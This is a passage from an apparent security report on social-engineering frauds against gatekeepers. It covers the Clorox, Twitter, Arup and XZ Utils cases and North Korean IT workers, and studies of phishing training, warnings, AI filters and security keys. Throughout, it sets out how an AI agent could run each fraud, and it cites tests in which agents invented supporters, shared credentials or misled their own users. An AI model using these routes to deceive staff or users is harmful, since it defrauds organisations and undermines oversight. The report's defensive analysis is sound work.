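In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had been posting on X about what it would do with money. Andreessen knew it was a bot and described the money as a grant with no conditions. Andy Ayrey, the researcher who created Truth Terminal, reviewed its posts before they appeared and controlled its accounts, so the bot could not have spent the money alone, and in practice Andreessen was funding Ayrey's experiment. When an unknown person later launched a cryptocurrency inspired by the bot's posts, people sent some of it to the bot's wallet. Their motive was more selfish than Andreessen's, since the bot's posts about it could raise the value of the coins they kept.

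When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion or a collaborator they relied on. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. GPT-4o did not need to organise the protests, because its users had their own reasons to campaign and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them.

The donors to the AI Village's charities and Andreessen appear to have been generous, judging by their own accounts. They knew they were dealing with AI systems and could have declined without losing anything. GPT-4o's users were attached to the model, so its removal was a personal loss. Such attachment can develop from behaviour that serves the system better than the user, though it isn't evidence of manipulation, since people also grow attached to cars and old software. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to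 GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. Training that rewards answers people like can produce such flattery without any plan by the model.

The test of whether people would still help if they knew all the facts works well when an agent hides its purpose, but less well when people help out of attachment. A devoted user may know exactly how a model was trained and still want to save it. An agent that deliberately created that devotion because it expected to need a defender would be manipulating the user, even if everything it told them was true. Its conversations might look much like those of a model that was merely trained to please, so the user's loyalty alone would not show whether the agent had created it deliberately.

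Loyal users also had limited power to keep GPT-4o available. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model on a given day. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month despite renewed protests.

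## Deceiving the staff who control accounts, payments and code

Paying people to run errands or winning users' loyalty will rarely get an agent a password to a company's network, a large payment or the chance to add code to a software release. People such as help-desk workers, payment clerks, hiring managers and software maintainers control these. Fraudsters have long deceived them, and in a few cases lawsuits, regulators' findings or public archives show which check failed. As far as anyone knows, humans ran all of these frauds.

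### A password reset at Clorox

On 11 August 2023, someone called the help desk that Cognizant, an IT services company, ran for the bleach maker Clorox. The caller posed as a Clorox employee, asked for new login details and, according to Clorox, got them. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and its complaint includes three partial transcripts. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one in which the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the help-desk worker replies, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

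Clorox alleges that the workers didn't check who was calling, for example by asking for an employee number or the name of the caller's manager. It also alleges that it had requested an updated reset procedure six months earlier. According to the security site CISO2CISO, Cognizant's service desk lead eventually used the words "Educated the team" to confirm that this had been done, which Clorox calls a blatant lie. In its complaint, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox says that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques".

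Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed. It also called Clorox's own cybersecurity "inept", CPO Magazine reports. Clorox wants $380 million, including $49 million for direct repair work, so each company has strong reasons to blame the other. Clorox also chose which parts of the calls to transcribe. Both accounts could be partly true. When one company writes the rules for resets and another answers the calls, each may assume the other is enforcing them.

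Asking the questions would probably have stopped an unprepared caller. A better-prepared one might have known the answers, since many people name their manager or team on LinkedIn. New York's financial regulator has warned of such callers. According to Duane Morris' *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Cybersecurity Threat Alert*, they use facts found online and voice-altering software when they ask help desks to reset passwords or move the second step of a login to a new device.

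On 14 August, three days after the call, Clorox told investors that it had found unauthorised activity on its systems.

An AI agent could make such a call today. ViKing, the automated caller from 2024, got passwords from people playing the role of secretaries. The agent would need a telephone line and the name of a real employee, both of which are easier to get than the password. It could then use the password to move through the network, which is ordinary hacking that agents can also do.

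### The callers who posed as Twitter's help desk

The people who broke into Twitter in July 2020 rang several employees and claimed to be from the company's IT help desk, responding to a problem with the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to work from home. The callers then directed them to a fake login page. Four employees gave up their login details, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*, and the intruders then hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies.

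The pretext worked partly because it was plausible. VPN trouble was common during the pandemic, as CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* points out, so a call about it was more likely to seem helpful than odd. The callers also knew personal details about the employees. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the hack because it regulates cryptocurrency firms, faulted Twitter for not tightening security when staff began working remotely.

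Twitter also required employees to approve a login separately after entering their password. But the callers entered each stolen password on the real site while the employee was still on the fake one, so the approval request arrived when the employee expected it, and some approved it. The check confirmed that the employee was present, but not that they were the person logging in.

Some employees suspected the calls and reported them to Twitter's fraud team, but another employee believed the callers before the warnings could stop them. The fraud became obvious the next day, when the hijacked accounts publicly asked for bitcoin, and it brought in only about $118,000. The alleged leader was a 17-year-old recent high-school graduate, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, so the method didn't require a professional criminal organisation.

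Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security failures by the US telecommunications company, describes a common fraud in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with junk mail, then pose as the help desk and offer to fix it. The offer is plausible because the employee has a real problem and the person offering help already seems to know about it.

An agent is well suited to most of this. It can call many employees at once, remember what each has said and pass on a password within seconds. The main uncertainty is whether it would sound like a colleague for long enough. ViKing's two-second silences would be out of place in a fast-moving call, though newer voice systems have shorter delays.

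### Fifteen transfers at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, purportedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but then joined a video call on which everyone else was an impostor posing as the chief financial officer or a colleague. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers.

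The video call persuaded the employee to drop a justified suspicion. Seeing and hearing several familiar people would normally be better evidence than an email, but the fraudsters had arranged the meeting. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes the police as saying that the fraudsters imitated the real staff using video and audio found on YouTube. The police also said that the fake footage was recorded in advance and that the people on screen did not hold a conversation with the employee. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud, but junior staff do not usually test a finance chief in front of colleagues.

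Confidentiality also gave the employee a reason not to tell anyone about the payments. Any limits Arup had on single payments did not stop fifteen transfers averaging about US$1.7 million. The fraud came to light only when the employee contacted headquarters, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

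An agent could research the company, write the first message and keep up the correspondence. It could also use commercial tools to imitate voices and faces, although the experiments described earlier tested text and speech, not group video calls. Receiving the money would be harder. The Arup fraudsters had five bank accounts ready, and banks ask for proof of identity before opening an account.

An agent without a bank account could deceive somebody into receiving money and passing it on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a property buyer in Missouri who followed false payment instructions and wired more than $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was also a victim, drawn into an overpayment scam by fraudsters who told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city office in Oregon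 sent more than $6 million to the same account, and its bank was able to recall the money because the earlier complaint had already led to a freeze.

### Applicants who were not who they claimed to be

The fraudsters who targeted Clorox, Twitter and Arup each sought a single decision from staff, while North Korea's remote IT workers seek a job, which brings a salary and months of legitimate access. They apply under stolen identities, usually for programming posts. Accomplices in the country where they claim to live receive the company laptops and run them in "laptop farms", so the workers appear to be working from there.

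Employers usually interview applicants, check their documents and order a background check. But a background check on a stolen identity returns a real person's clean record without showing that the applicant is that person. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 said it had hired a worker using a stolen identity after four video interviews and a clear background check. The application photo was a stock picture altered with AI, and the person on camera looked enough like it to pass. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud when its security software raised an alarm about malware loading on the recruit's laptop.

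That worker did something the company could notice, but others just do the job. Verizon found that most of the activity aimed to raise money through payroll, and that some employers were surprised to learn that their best new recruits had lied about who they were. Employers usually trust people who do good work, so it may have helped the fraud go undetected. The FBI reports that some workers also used their access to steal company data.

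The number of workers is uncertain. Verizon estimates that they used about 15,000 possible stolen identities, with each worker using three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon itself says only that the number is in the low thousands.

An AI agent could write the applications, pass written tests and do much of the programming. It would still need identity documents, a face for the interviews, somebody to plug in the laptop and a bank account for the salary. The North Korean workers could not appear in person either, so they relied on accomplices. An agent could find such accomplices through a marketplace such as RentAHuman. The interview is probably the hardest stage to automate, but an agent could avoid it by applying to employers that hire contractors by text alone.

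### The tired maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 a contributor called Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In spring 2022 other accounts, under names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the public mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the work was an unpaid hobby.

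Whoever ran the accounts was asking Collin to share control, on the pretext that impatient users needed updates. Jia Tan, by then a proven contributor, was the obvious person to help. Over the following months Collin let Jia Tan approve changes and publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way to take over computers that ran it.

Code review, in which a maintainer reads a proposed change before accepting it, failed here because Jia Tan, who submitted the malicious code, had become a reviewer. Jia Tan also hid parts of the code in files that looked like test data and in the packaged release, which fewer people examine than the public source code. Most of Jia Tan's earlier contributions had been real improvements, so Collin had good evidence that Jia Tan was skilled and no sign of bad intent.

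Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code by chance in March 2024 while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. The malicious versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the accounts. Many investigators suspect that the complaining users and Jia Tan worked together, because the users had little other history online and disappeared once they got what they wanted.

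This fraud required no voice, face or bank account, so an AI agent could come closer to carrying it out alone than any of the others. The agent in AISI's test also used invented supporters, though all within a day and a half. Several agents might also each play a different person. The Record reports that agents in separate sessions of that test discovered each other through GitHub and began sharing credentials.

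Jia Tan's patience would be harder for an agent to match. The campaign lasted more than two years, and no public test has shown an agent keeping up a deception for that long. But an agent could contribute to hundreds of projects at once and wait for any tired maintainer to accept its help, which was not practical for a small human team. Its good contributions would take little effort to produce and would be welcome.

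### What the official figures count

Individual cases don't show how common such frauds are. The FBI and Verizon publish large annual counts, but the FBI counts complaints and losses, while Verizon counts security failures at organisations. Verizon's figures cover the year to October 2025.

| Source and category | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime | 1,008,597 complaints, $20.9 billion | reports by victims in 2025, and the losses they gave |
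| FBI, business email compromise | 24,768 complaints, $3.05 billion | mainly fraudulent payments obtained by imitating or taking over a business contact's email |
| FBI, phishing and spoofing | 191,561 complaints, $216 million | deceptive messages and false sender identities |
| FBI, AI-related | 22,364 complaints, $893 million | complaints of any type that the FBI labelled as involving AI |
| Verizon, all breaches | 22,625 | cases in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data |
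| Verizon, social engineering | 3,814 breaches (17%) | breaches that fit its pattern for deceiving people |
| Verizon, phishing as the way in | 16% | share of breaches that began with a deceptive message |
| Verizon, pretexting as the way in | 6% | share of breaches that began with a live deceptive exchange |

Verizon uses "pretexting" more narrowly than this report uses "pretext", reserving it for exchanges in which the attacker responds to the victim, such as a password-reset call. It classes an email with a false story and a link as phishing. Verizon's widely quoted figure of 62% for the "human element" includes people's mistakes as well as deception.

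Verizon's count of breaches can leave out very costly frauds. Arup said that its internal systems remained secure, so its loss would not count as a breach unless the fraudsters also obtained data. The FBI's totals include fraud losses but understate the cost of ransomware, which is software that blocks access to a victim's files until the victim pays, because they do not normally include lost business or outside repair work. Reported losses from all 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 totalled $32 million, less than the $49 million that Clorox alone says it spent on repairs after its 2023 attack.

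The FBI's figures on business email fraud are the closest official measure of fraud against payment staff. The average complaint involved about $123,000, and Arup lost roughly 200 times that. Reported losses rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, although AI models improved greatly. Losses would probably have risen more if the models had made payment staff much easier to deceive. But companies and banks may also have improved their defences, and most of these crimes happened before the models of 2026 existed.

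The AI-related label covers about 4% of reported losses, but it is a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. Verizon's figures support the earlier doubt about whether agents would need to deceive anyone. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, about twice the share for phishing.

### Why the cases cannot show how often checks fail

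All the frauds described above worked, at least for a while. A help desk that refuses a suspicious caller has no reason to sue, and newspapers do not report payments that a clerk declined to make, so published cases can show in detail how a check failed but not how many other attempts it stopped. If 100 published frauds defeated a check, it may have failed in 50% of 200 attempts or in 0.1% of 100,000.

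Even large datasets include only some attacks. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack enters the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, it met the quality criteria and a contributor had access to it. The finding that ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches therefore does not mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it. The IBM study summarised in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* has a similar limitation. It found social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13% of attacks, but all 602 organisations it studied had suffered a breach.

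The selection also makes it hard to tell which weaknesses matter. Among attempted frauds,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{weak check}) = \frac{P(\text{weak check} \mid \text{success})\,P(\text{success})}{P(\text{weak check})}$$

Published cases help to estimate only the first term on the top line, so by themselves they can't show whether a practice made help desks easier to deceive. Suppose that 90% of the help desks that fraudsters deceived had identified callers by employee number. If 90% of all the help desks they tried did the same, the practice made no difference. If only 30% did, attempts against help desks that used the practice succeeded 21 times as often as attempts against the others.

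The public record leaves out many failed attempts and some successful frauds, probably including some of the most skilful. Freund found the XZ code because it caused a half-second delay, which a more careful attacker might have avoided. Verizon estimates that there are thousands of North Korean workers, but the FBI identified only dozens of victim companies through complaints. Employers don't have to disclose that they hired such a worker, and some presumably don't know they did.

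Recovery figures have a similar bias. When the FBI's recovery team intervened in 2025, it helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters had tried to steal, or 58%. But it intervened in only 3,900 incidents, and the frozen money equals about 3% of all losses reported that year. A company that discovers a fraud weeks after the payment should not expect to recover 58%.

Tests that companies run on their own staff give a better estimate of how often people are deceived, because the tester knows how many attempts were made. Verizon found a median click rate of 1.4% in simulated email campaigns and about 2% in those that used voice calls or text messages. But only 35 campaigns used calls or texts, and clicking is a much smaller step than resetting a password or making a payment.

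### Weaknesses the cases share

The gatekeepers' procedures shared several weaknesses, despite their very different settings. The most basic was that one person could skip or satisfy the check alone. A written rule offers little protection if the only person enforcing it is also the person under pressure. At Clorox's help desk, the system evidently issued a new password whether or not the worker had asked any questions. The Arup employee could send fifteen large payments on the basis of a meeting, and Collin could hand over publishing rights without anyone else's agreement.

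Gatekeepers also had reasons to agree. Verizon observes that it is harder to train help-desk staff not to help a manipulator than to teach people to spot a malicious email. Collin faced public complaints that he was letting users down. The Arup employee believed the request came from a senior executive.

Several checks relied on things an outsider could learn, copy or build up. Many colleagues know an employee's number and manager's name. The faces and voices of Arup's executives were on YouTube, and the background checks on North Korean applicants relied on details that thieves had already stolen. Jia Tan's reputation rested on real work, but that work showed competence, not honesty. AI models make all of this easier, since they can collect facts about thousands of people, imitate a voice or write useful code.

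The fraudsters also controlled the places where their victims looked for reassurance. They supplied the login page at Twitter, the meeting at Arup and, apparently, the dissatisfied users of XZ Utils. More evidence from the same source made the victims more confident but did not make the story more likely to be true. The frauds finally came to light through something the fraudsters did not control, such as a conversation with headquarters, an alarm on a laptop or an unexplained delay. The Arup employee could have spoken to headquarters from the start but did so only after the fifteenth transfer.

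## Defences that depend on people noticing

Some of the people targeted in the Arup and Twitter frauds were suspicious, and a student exposed the malicious code in AISI's test. Many organisations rely on such vigilance. They train staff to recognise deception, put warnings on suspicious messages and use filters to catch what staff might miss.

### What phishing training changes

Large employers commonly use two kinds of training, an annual security course that everybody must take and embedded training, in which the employer sends staff a simulated phishing email and anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examined both at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The medical centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing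 email a month for eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while the other four groups each saw a different version of the embedded training.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The annual course made no measurable difference. Staff who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as staff who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

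The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. A notice about resetting an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while a supposed change to the holiday policy got 30.8%. Training also seemed to help least against the emails that fooled the most people. For one crude message about a login problem, the click rate was 3.4% in the control group and about 1% in the trained groups. For the holiday message, it was 31% in the control group and between 30% and 32% in the trained groups. Training would presumably give people less protection against an AI agent that writes convincing messages.

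The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches only people who click, typically about a tenth of recipients each month. Many of those people ignore it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that embedded training made employees slightly more likely to click on phishing emails. Over 15 months, a logistics, finance and transport company with more than 56,000 employees sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 of them. Half would see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the other half clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it had made them feel safe,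 which may explain the result, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which Rozema and Davis studied 12,511 employees and found no significant effect from either lectures or interactive training.

Many people who avoided one phishing email clicked on a later one. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once after the first month and 56% after the eighth. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 32% of participants clicked at least once, and participants took a dangerous next step, such as entering login details or letting a document run a program, after 73% of recorded clicks. That overstates the rate for links, because the company could not see when someone only opened an attachment, and some people may have entered false details. Even so, it suggests that office workers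 who click can be fairly likely to go on to comply.

### The defenders' case

Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded training at UC San Diego Health, replied that the results were "not only unsurprising but also predictable" in light of research on how people learn. The company sells training, but the experiment gives some support to the idea that better training would be more effective. Among people given an interactive exercise, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who hadn't. A reduction of that size would lower a 10% click rate to about 8%.

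The people who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because people who finished a plain training page did not improve. But finishing the plain page took one click on a button at the bottom, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so people who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious than those who finished the page.

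Making everyone finish the training might not help either. In a follow-up experiment by Lain and others, which Ho and colleagues summarise, neither making the training compulsory nor offering rewards made it more effective. Trained staff also did no better than staff who only got an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. If the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson, an employer could get it for less money. ViKing's secretaries fit that explanation, since they were told exactly what to protect minutes before the calls.

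Supporters of training can also point to studies that follow staff through a programme. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for 12 months. Such studies need an untrained comparison group, because clicks may fall only because the later emails were easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, the difference in clicks between the password notice and the holiday message was many times larger than any plausible effect of training.

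### Reporting, and how fast it works

A better argument for training is that an employee who reports a message can protect everyone else who received it. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so their results don't count against this argument. Lain and colleagues examined it after the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious emails.

Employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails and stayed willing to report them throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months, the researchers used reports to find 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. A second, slower filter sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

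Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that one report would arrive within five minutes "with high probability". Their figures imply a chance of about 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. Participants clicked on nearly 6% of the simulated emails, so about six of the 100 recipients would click, some of them probably before the company could react. Reporting can limit further clicks, but an agent that needs only one password may already have it. Only 6% of participants who took the dangerous step reported the email immediately afterwards.

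The experiment shows that reporting works, but not that training improves it, because Lain and colleagues did not compare reports from trained and untrained staff. Telling people that they had correctly identified a malicious email did increase reporting. An employer could therefore install a reporting button and thank people for using it without buying any training.

Reporting also protects best against mass mailings. One report can lead a company to thousands of similar emails, but an agent can write a different message to every target, or write to only one person. Volunteers who judged personalised emails were also less inclined to report the most detailed ones, as described earlier. A phone call may leave no copy of the message to circulate.

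### Recognising a synthetic voice

Some people hope to protect themselves by listening for signs that a caller is a machine. Bhatti and colleagues tested this with 16 recordings of scam call openings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, about banking, tax and prizes. Two synthetic voices and two human speakers read the same scripts, which included hesitations such as "um".

The 22 listeners classified the recordings correctly 37.5% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for synthetic. They were usually fairly confident, and relied on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, which the synthetic voices also had. With so few voices, the below-chance result may reflect these particular recordings rather than a general tendency to mistake each kind of voice for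 the other. But the researchers cite a review of 56 studies that found people's ability to detect deepfakes inconsistent and often too poor to rely on.

The synthetic voices were generic and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew. Someone who has worked with a finance director for ten years might notice an odd phrase in an imitation of the director, but the familiar voice might also make them less watchful.

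Being able to tell AI voices from human ones would be of limited use, because some fraudsters are human and a growing number of legitimate callers are machines. Many people also seem to have told ViKing secrets while suspecting that it was a machine. And because listeners sometimes mistake human voices for AI, an employee who hangs up on every suspected machine would also hang up on some real colleagues.

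### Warnings while the deception is under way

A warning attached to a message reaches people when they have to decide. Lain and colleagues divided their participants into three groups of about equal size. One group saw no warnings, one saw a short warning that an email "looks suspicious", and one saw a longer warning that gave reasons. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short warnings 1,427 times and the group with detailed warnings 1,289 times. Either warning therefore prevented roughly two thirds of clicks, far more than training did in any of these experiments, and adding reasons made no significant difference.

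This probably overstates what warnings achieve in practice. The company added them to simulated phishing emails but not to the genuine emails that its filter classed as doubtful. Employees could therefore have learned that a warning always meant phishing, or even a test. If warnings often appeared on emails from real customers, people would have more reason to ignore them.

Warning people during a phone call is harder because the caller can respond to the warning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, played 98 people a simulated call from a supposed prosecutor, a common scam in South Korea. The call had five stages, beginning with the caller describing an invented criminal case and ending with a summons for questioning. One group got no help, and a second got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. For the third group, an AI model trained on 571 real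 scam calls predicted at each stage what the caller would say next. The idea is that seeing the caller follow a predicted script will convince people that the call is a scam.

Participants rated their suspicion at every stage, but the groups differed significantly only in the last two. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without help, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the predictions. At the summons, the scores were 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73. The single warning provided most of the benefit of the predictions and is much simpler to deliver, although software still has to recognise the request for financial information as part of a scam.

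Suspicion also fell in every group in the middle of the call, when the caller set up a supposedly recorded investigation. The official-sounding procedure seems to have reassured people even though the researchers had told them the caller might be a scammer. Real victims get no such notice, so a warning could have a larger or smaller effect on them. Kim and colleagues measured only suspicion, and suspicious people sometimes comply, as the Arup employee did. Their model was also trained on one kind of scam with a standard script, and an AI agent that invents a new pretext for each person would be harder to predict.

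### AI filters

An AI filter can also read each message and judge whether it is deceptive, so it can catch a well-written email that contains no known malicious link. Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no legitimate ones. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

The 97.25% is in fact the share of malicious emails that Claude caught, 353 out of 363. Only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, so a program that flagged every email would have been right 95% of the time. Claude flagged none of the legitimate emails, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Still, it caught all the emails written by AI or by human experts, and its ten misses were everyday phishing emails. On the same emails, GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the malicious ones and wrongly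 flagged two of the legitimate ones. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may do better, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o is a reason to test a filter before trusting it.

The instructions a model receives can matter as much as the choice of model. Litvak tested 11 models as email assistants that decide whether to follow the links in a message. Each model judged 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, under ten different sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to be an efficient assistant. The efficiency instructions were not an attempt at sabotage, and a company that wanted its assistant to avoid delays might well write something similar.

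When told to put security first, the 11 models let through an average of 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate email, which would make an assistant useless. Litvak found a better balance by telling the models to compare the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) with the link's domain. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked 3.8% of legitimate email.

That result depended heavily on the test emails, because the two domains matched in nearly all the legitimate ones. Real colleagues often send links to outside services, and when Litvak tested 100 invented emails of that kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. When the phishing emails also had matching domains, it caught only 30%. Attackers can arrange such a match, so a rule that stops careless fraudsters may not stop an agent that plans ahead.

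### Test results and real inboxes

Even a filter whose test results are accurate can raise mostly false alarms in use, because most real email is harmless. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, 10 of them phishing. Its filter catches 97.25% of phishing, as Claude did, and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. The table compares the expected results with those the same filter would produce on Heiding's collection.

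| | Heiding's collection | The office |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 363 | 10 |
| Legitimate emails | 18 | 9,990 |
| Phishing caught | 353 | about 10 |
| Legitimate emails flagged | fewer than 1 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged emails that are phishing | over 99% | about 9% |

The filter is equally good in both columns. In the office, though, about ten of every eleven alarms are false because there are so many more legitimate emails to be wrong about. In general, if $b$ is the share of email that is phishing, $d$ the share of phishing that the filter catches and $f$ the share of legitimate email that it flags, then

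$$P(\text{phishing} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate $f$, and Heiding's 18 legitimate emails are too few to measure it reliably. At the 3.8% rate from Litvak's better instructions, the office would get about 380 false alarms and nine real ones. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a filter is useful here, since one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of the office's email correctly.

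False alarms weaken every defence that relies on people's attention. Staff who find that ten warnings in eleven are wrong will probably start to ignore them, including the real one. An office can reduce the problem by using a sensitive filter only to select emails for a closer check. It can also select emails that employees report. Of the 7,191 reports in Lain's experiment that did not concern simulated emails, about 18% concerned something worse than spam. Most were still false alarms, but 18% is a far higher share than in an ordinary inbox.

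The messages a filter misses also matter when the sender is persistent. If each message had an independent 2.75% chance of getting past the filter, an agent that sent 25 of them would have a 50% chance of getting at least one through. But a filter would tend to treat similar messages the same way, so the agent would have to vary its approach.

### Users misled by their own agents

An AI agent may only need to deceive its own user, who can often give it access or approve a payment. The user has chosen to delegate the work and expects the agent to help, which makes deception harder to notice. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 303 people, nearly all of whom used AI models regularly.

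Each participant completed three tasks, from a set of nine, with an agent's help. The researchers had corrupted the agents without telling the participants. A recruitment agent favoured a candidate whose CV contained hidden instructions, and a travel agent inflated one company's price to steer the user to another. An email agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. These agents were following an outsider's instructions, but an agent pursuing its own goals would look much the same to the user, who would see a helpful agent and a misleading result.

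The researchers also varied the warnings. Some participants saw a single notice at the start, and some saw a reminder beside every response. Others got an alert when the agent's output was suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing, much as users must respond when an agent asks for approval. After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something, or were unsure | Correctly described the problem |
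|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | not compared here |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Interrupting people helped, but three quarters still noticed nothing. The difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, but the gap between the opening notice and the alert is large enough to hold with either set. A real product would have to detect suspicious output itself, and its false alarms would teach users to click through the alerts. Users would also need to stop the agent in time, which the study did not measure.

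Technical expertise did not help. With only the opening notice, 6.8% of the technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues argue that experts focus on the quality of the work and take the agent's honesty for granted, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. People who started out with less trust in AI noticed more.

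Some warnings backfired. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception often said they trusted agents more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The employees who felt safe after seeing a phishing training page seem to have made a similar mistake, taking a sign of danger as proof that somebody was protecting them.

The alert worked best when checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, where a quick look at the result could reveal it. The share rose less for the travel booking (7.9% to 15%) and the email agent (9.3% to 15%), because the user had to compare prices or examine messages. Approving a payment to a supplier is closer to the travel booking, because the screen shows the amount and the account number, but the user cannot tell from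 them whether the account belongs to the supplier.

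## Defences that hold when a person is deceived

Several controls are meant to ensure that even if somebody believes the pretext, that belief alone doesn't release a password, a payment or an approval. For example, a company can require its clerks to telephone the supplier about every change of bank account. A clerk who can't tell from the screen whether an account belongs to the supplier then has to check, even without suspecting anything.

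### Logins that leave nothing to give away

Phishing-resistant authentication logs people in with a cryptographic key tied to the real site. When an employee registers, a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer) creates a pair of linked numbers. The site stores the public number, which can check signatures but not make them. The private number stays on the device. At each login, the site sends a new random value, the browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs both. The site then checks the signature.

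Suppose a caller directs the employee to a perfect copy of the login page. The browser reports the copy's address, the device has no key for that address, and the login fails. Even if the employee believes the caller, they have no secret to read out. The callers who deceived Twitter's staff in 2020 typed each stolen password into the real site within moments. That would not have worked against this device, because a signature made for one address is not valid at another.

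The best field evidence comes from Google's *New research* (2019), which summarises a year-long study with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. Google asked for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, and how well this worked depended heavily on the kind of proof.

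| Extra proof | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Question, such as the last sign-in location | as little as 10% | also weak, no figure given |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key only | 100% | 100% |

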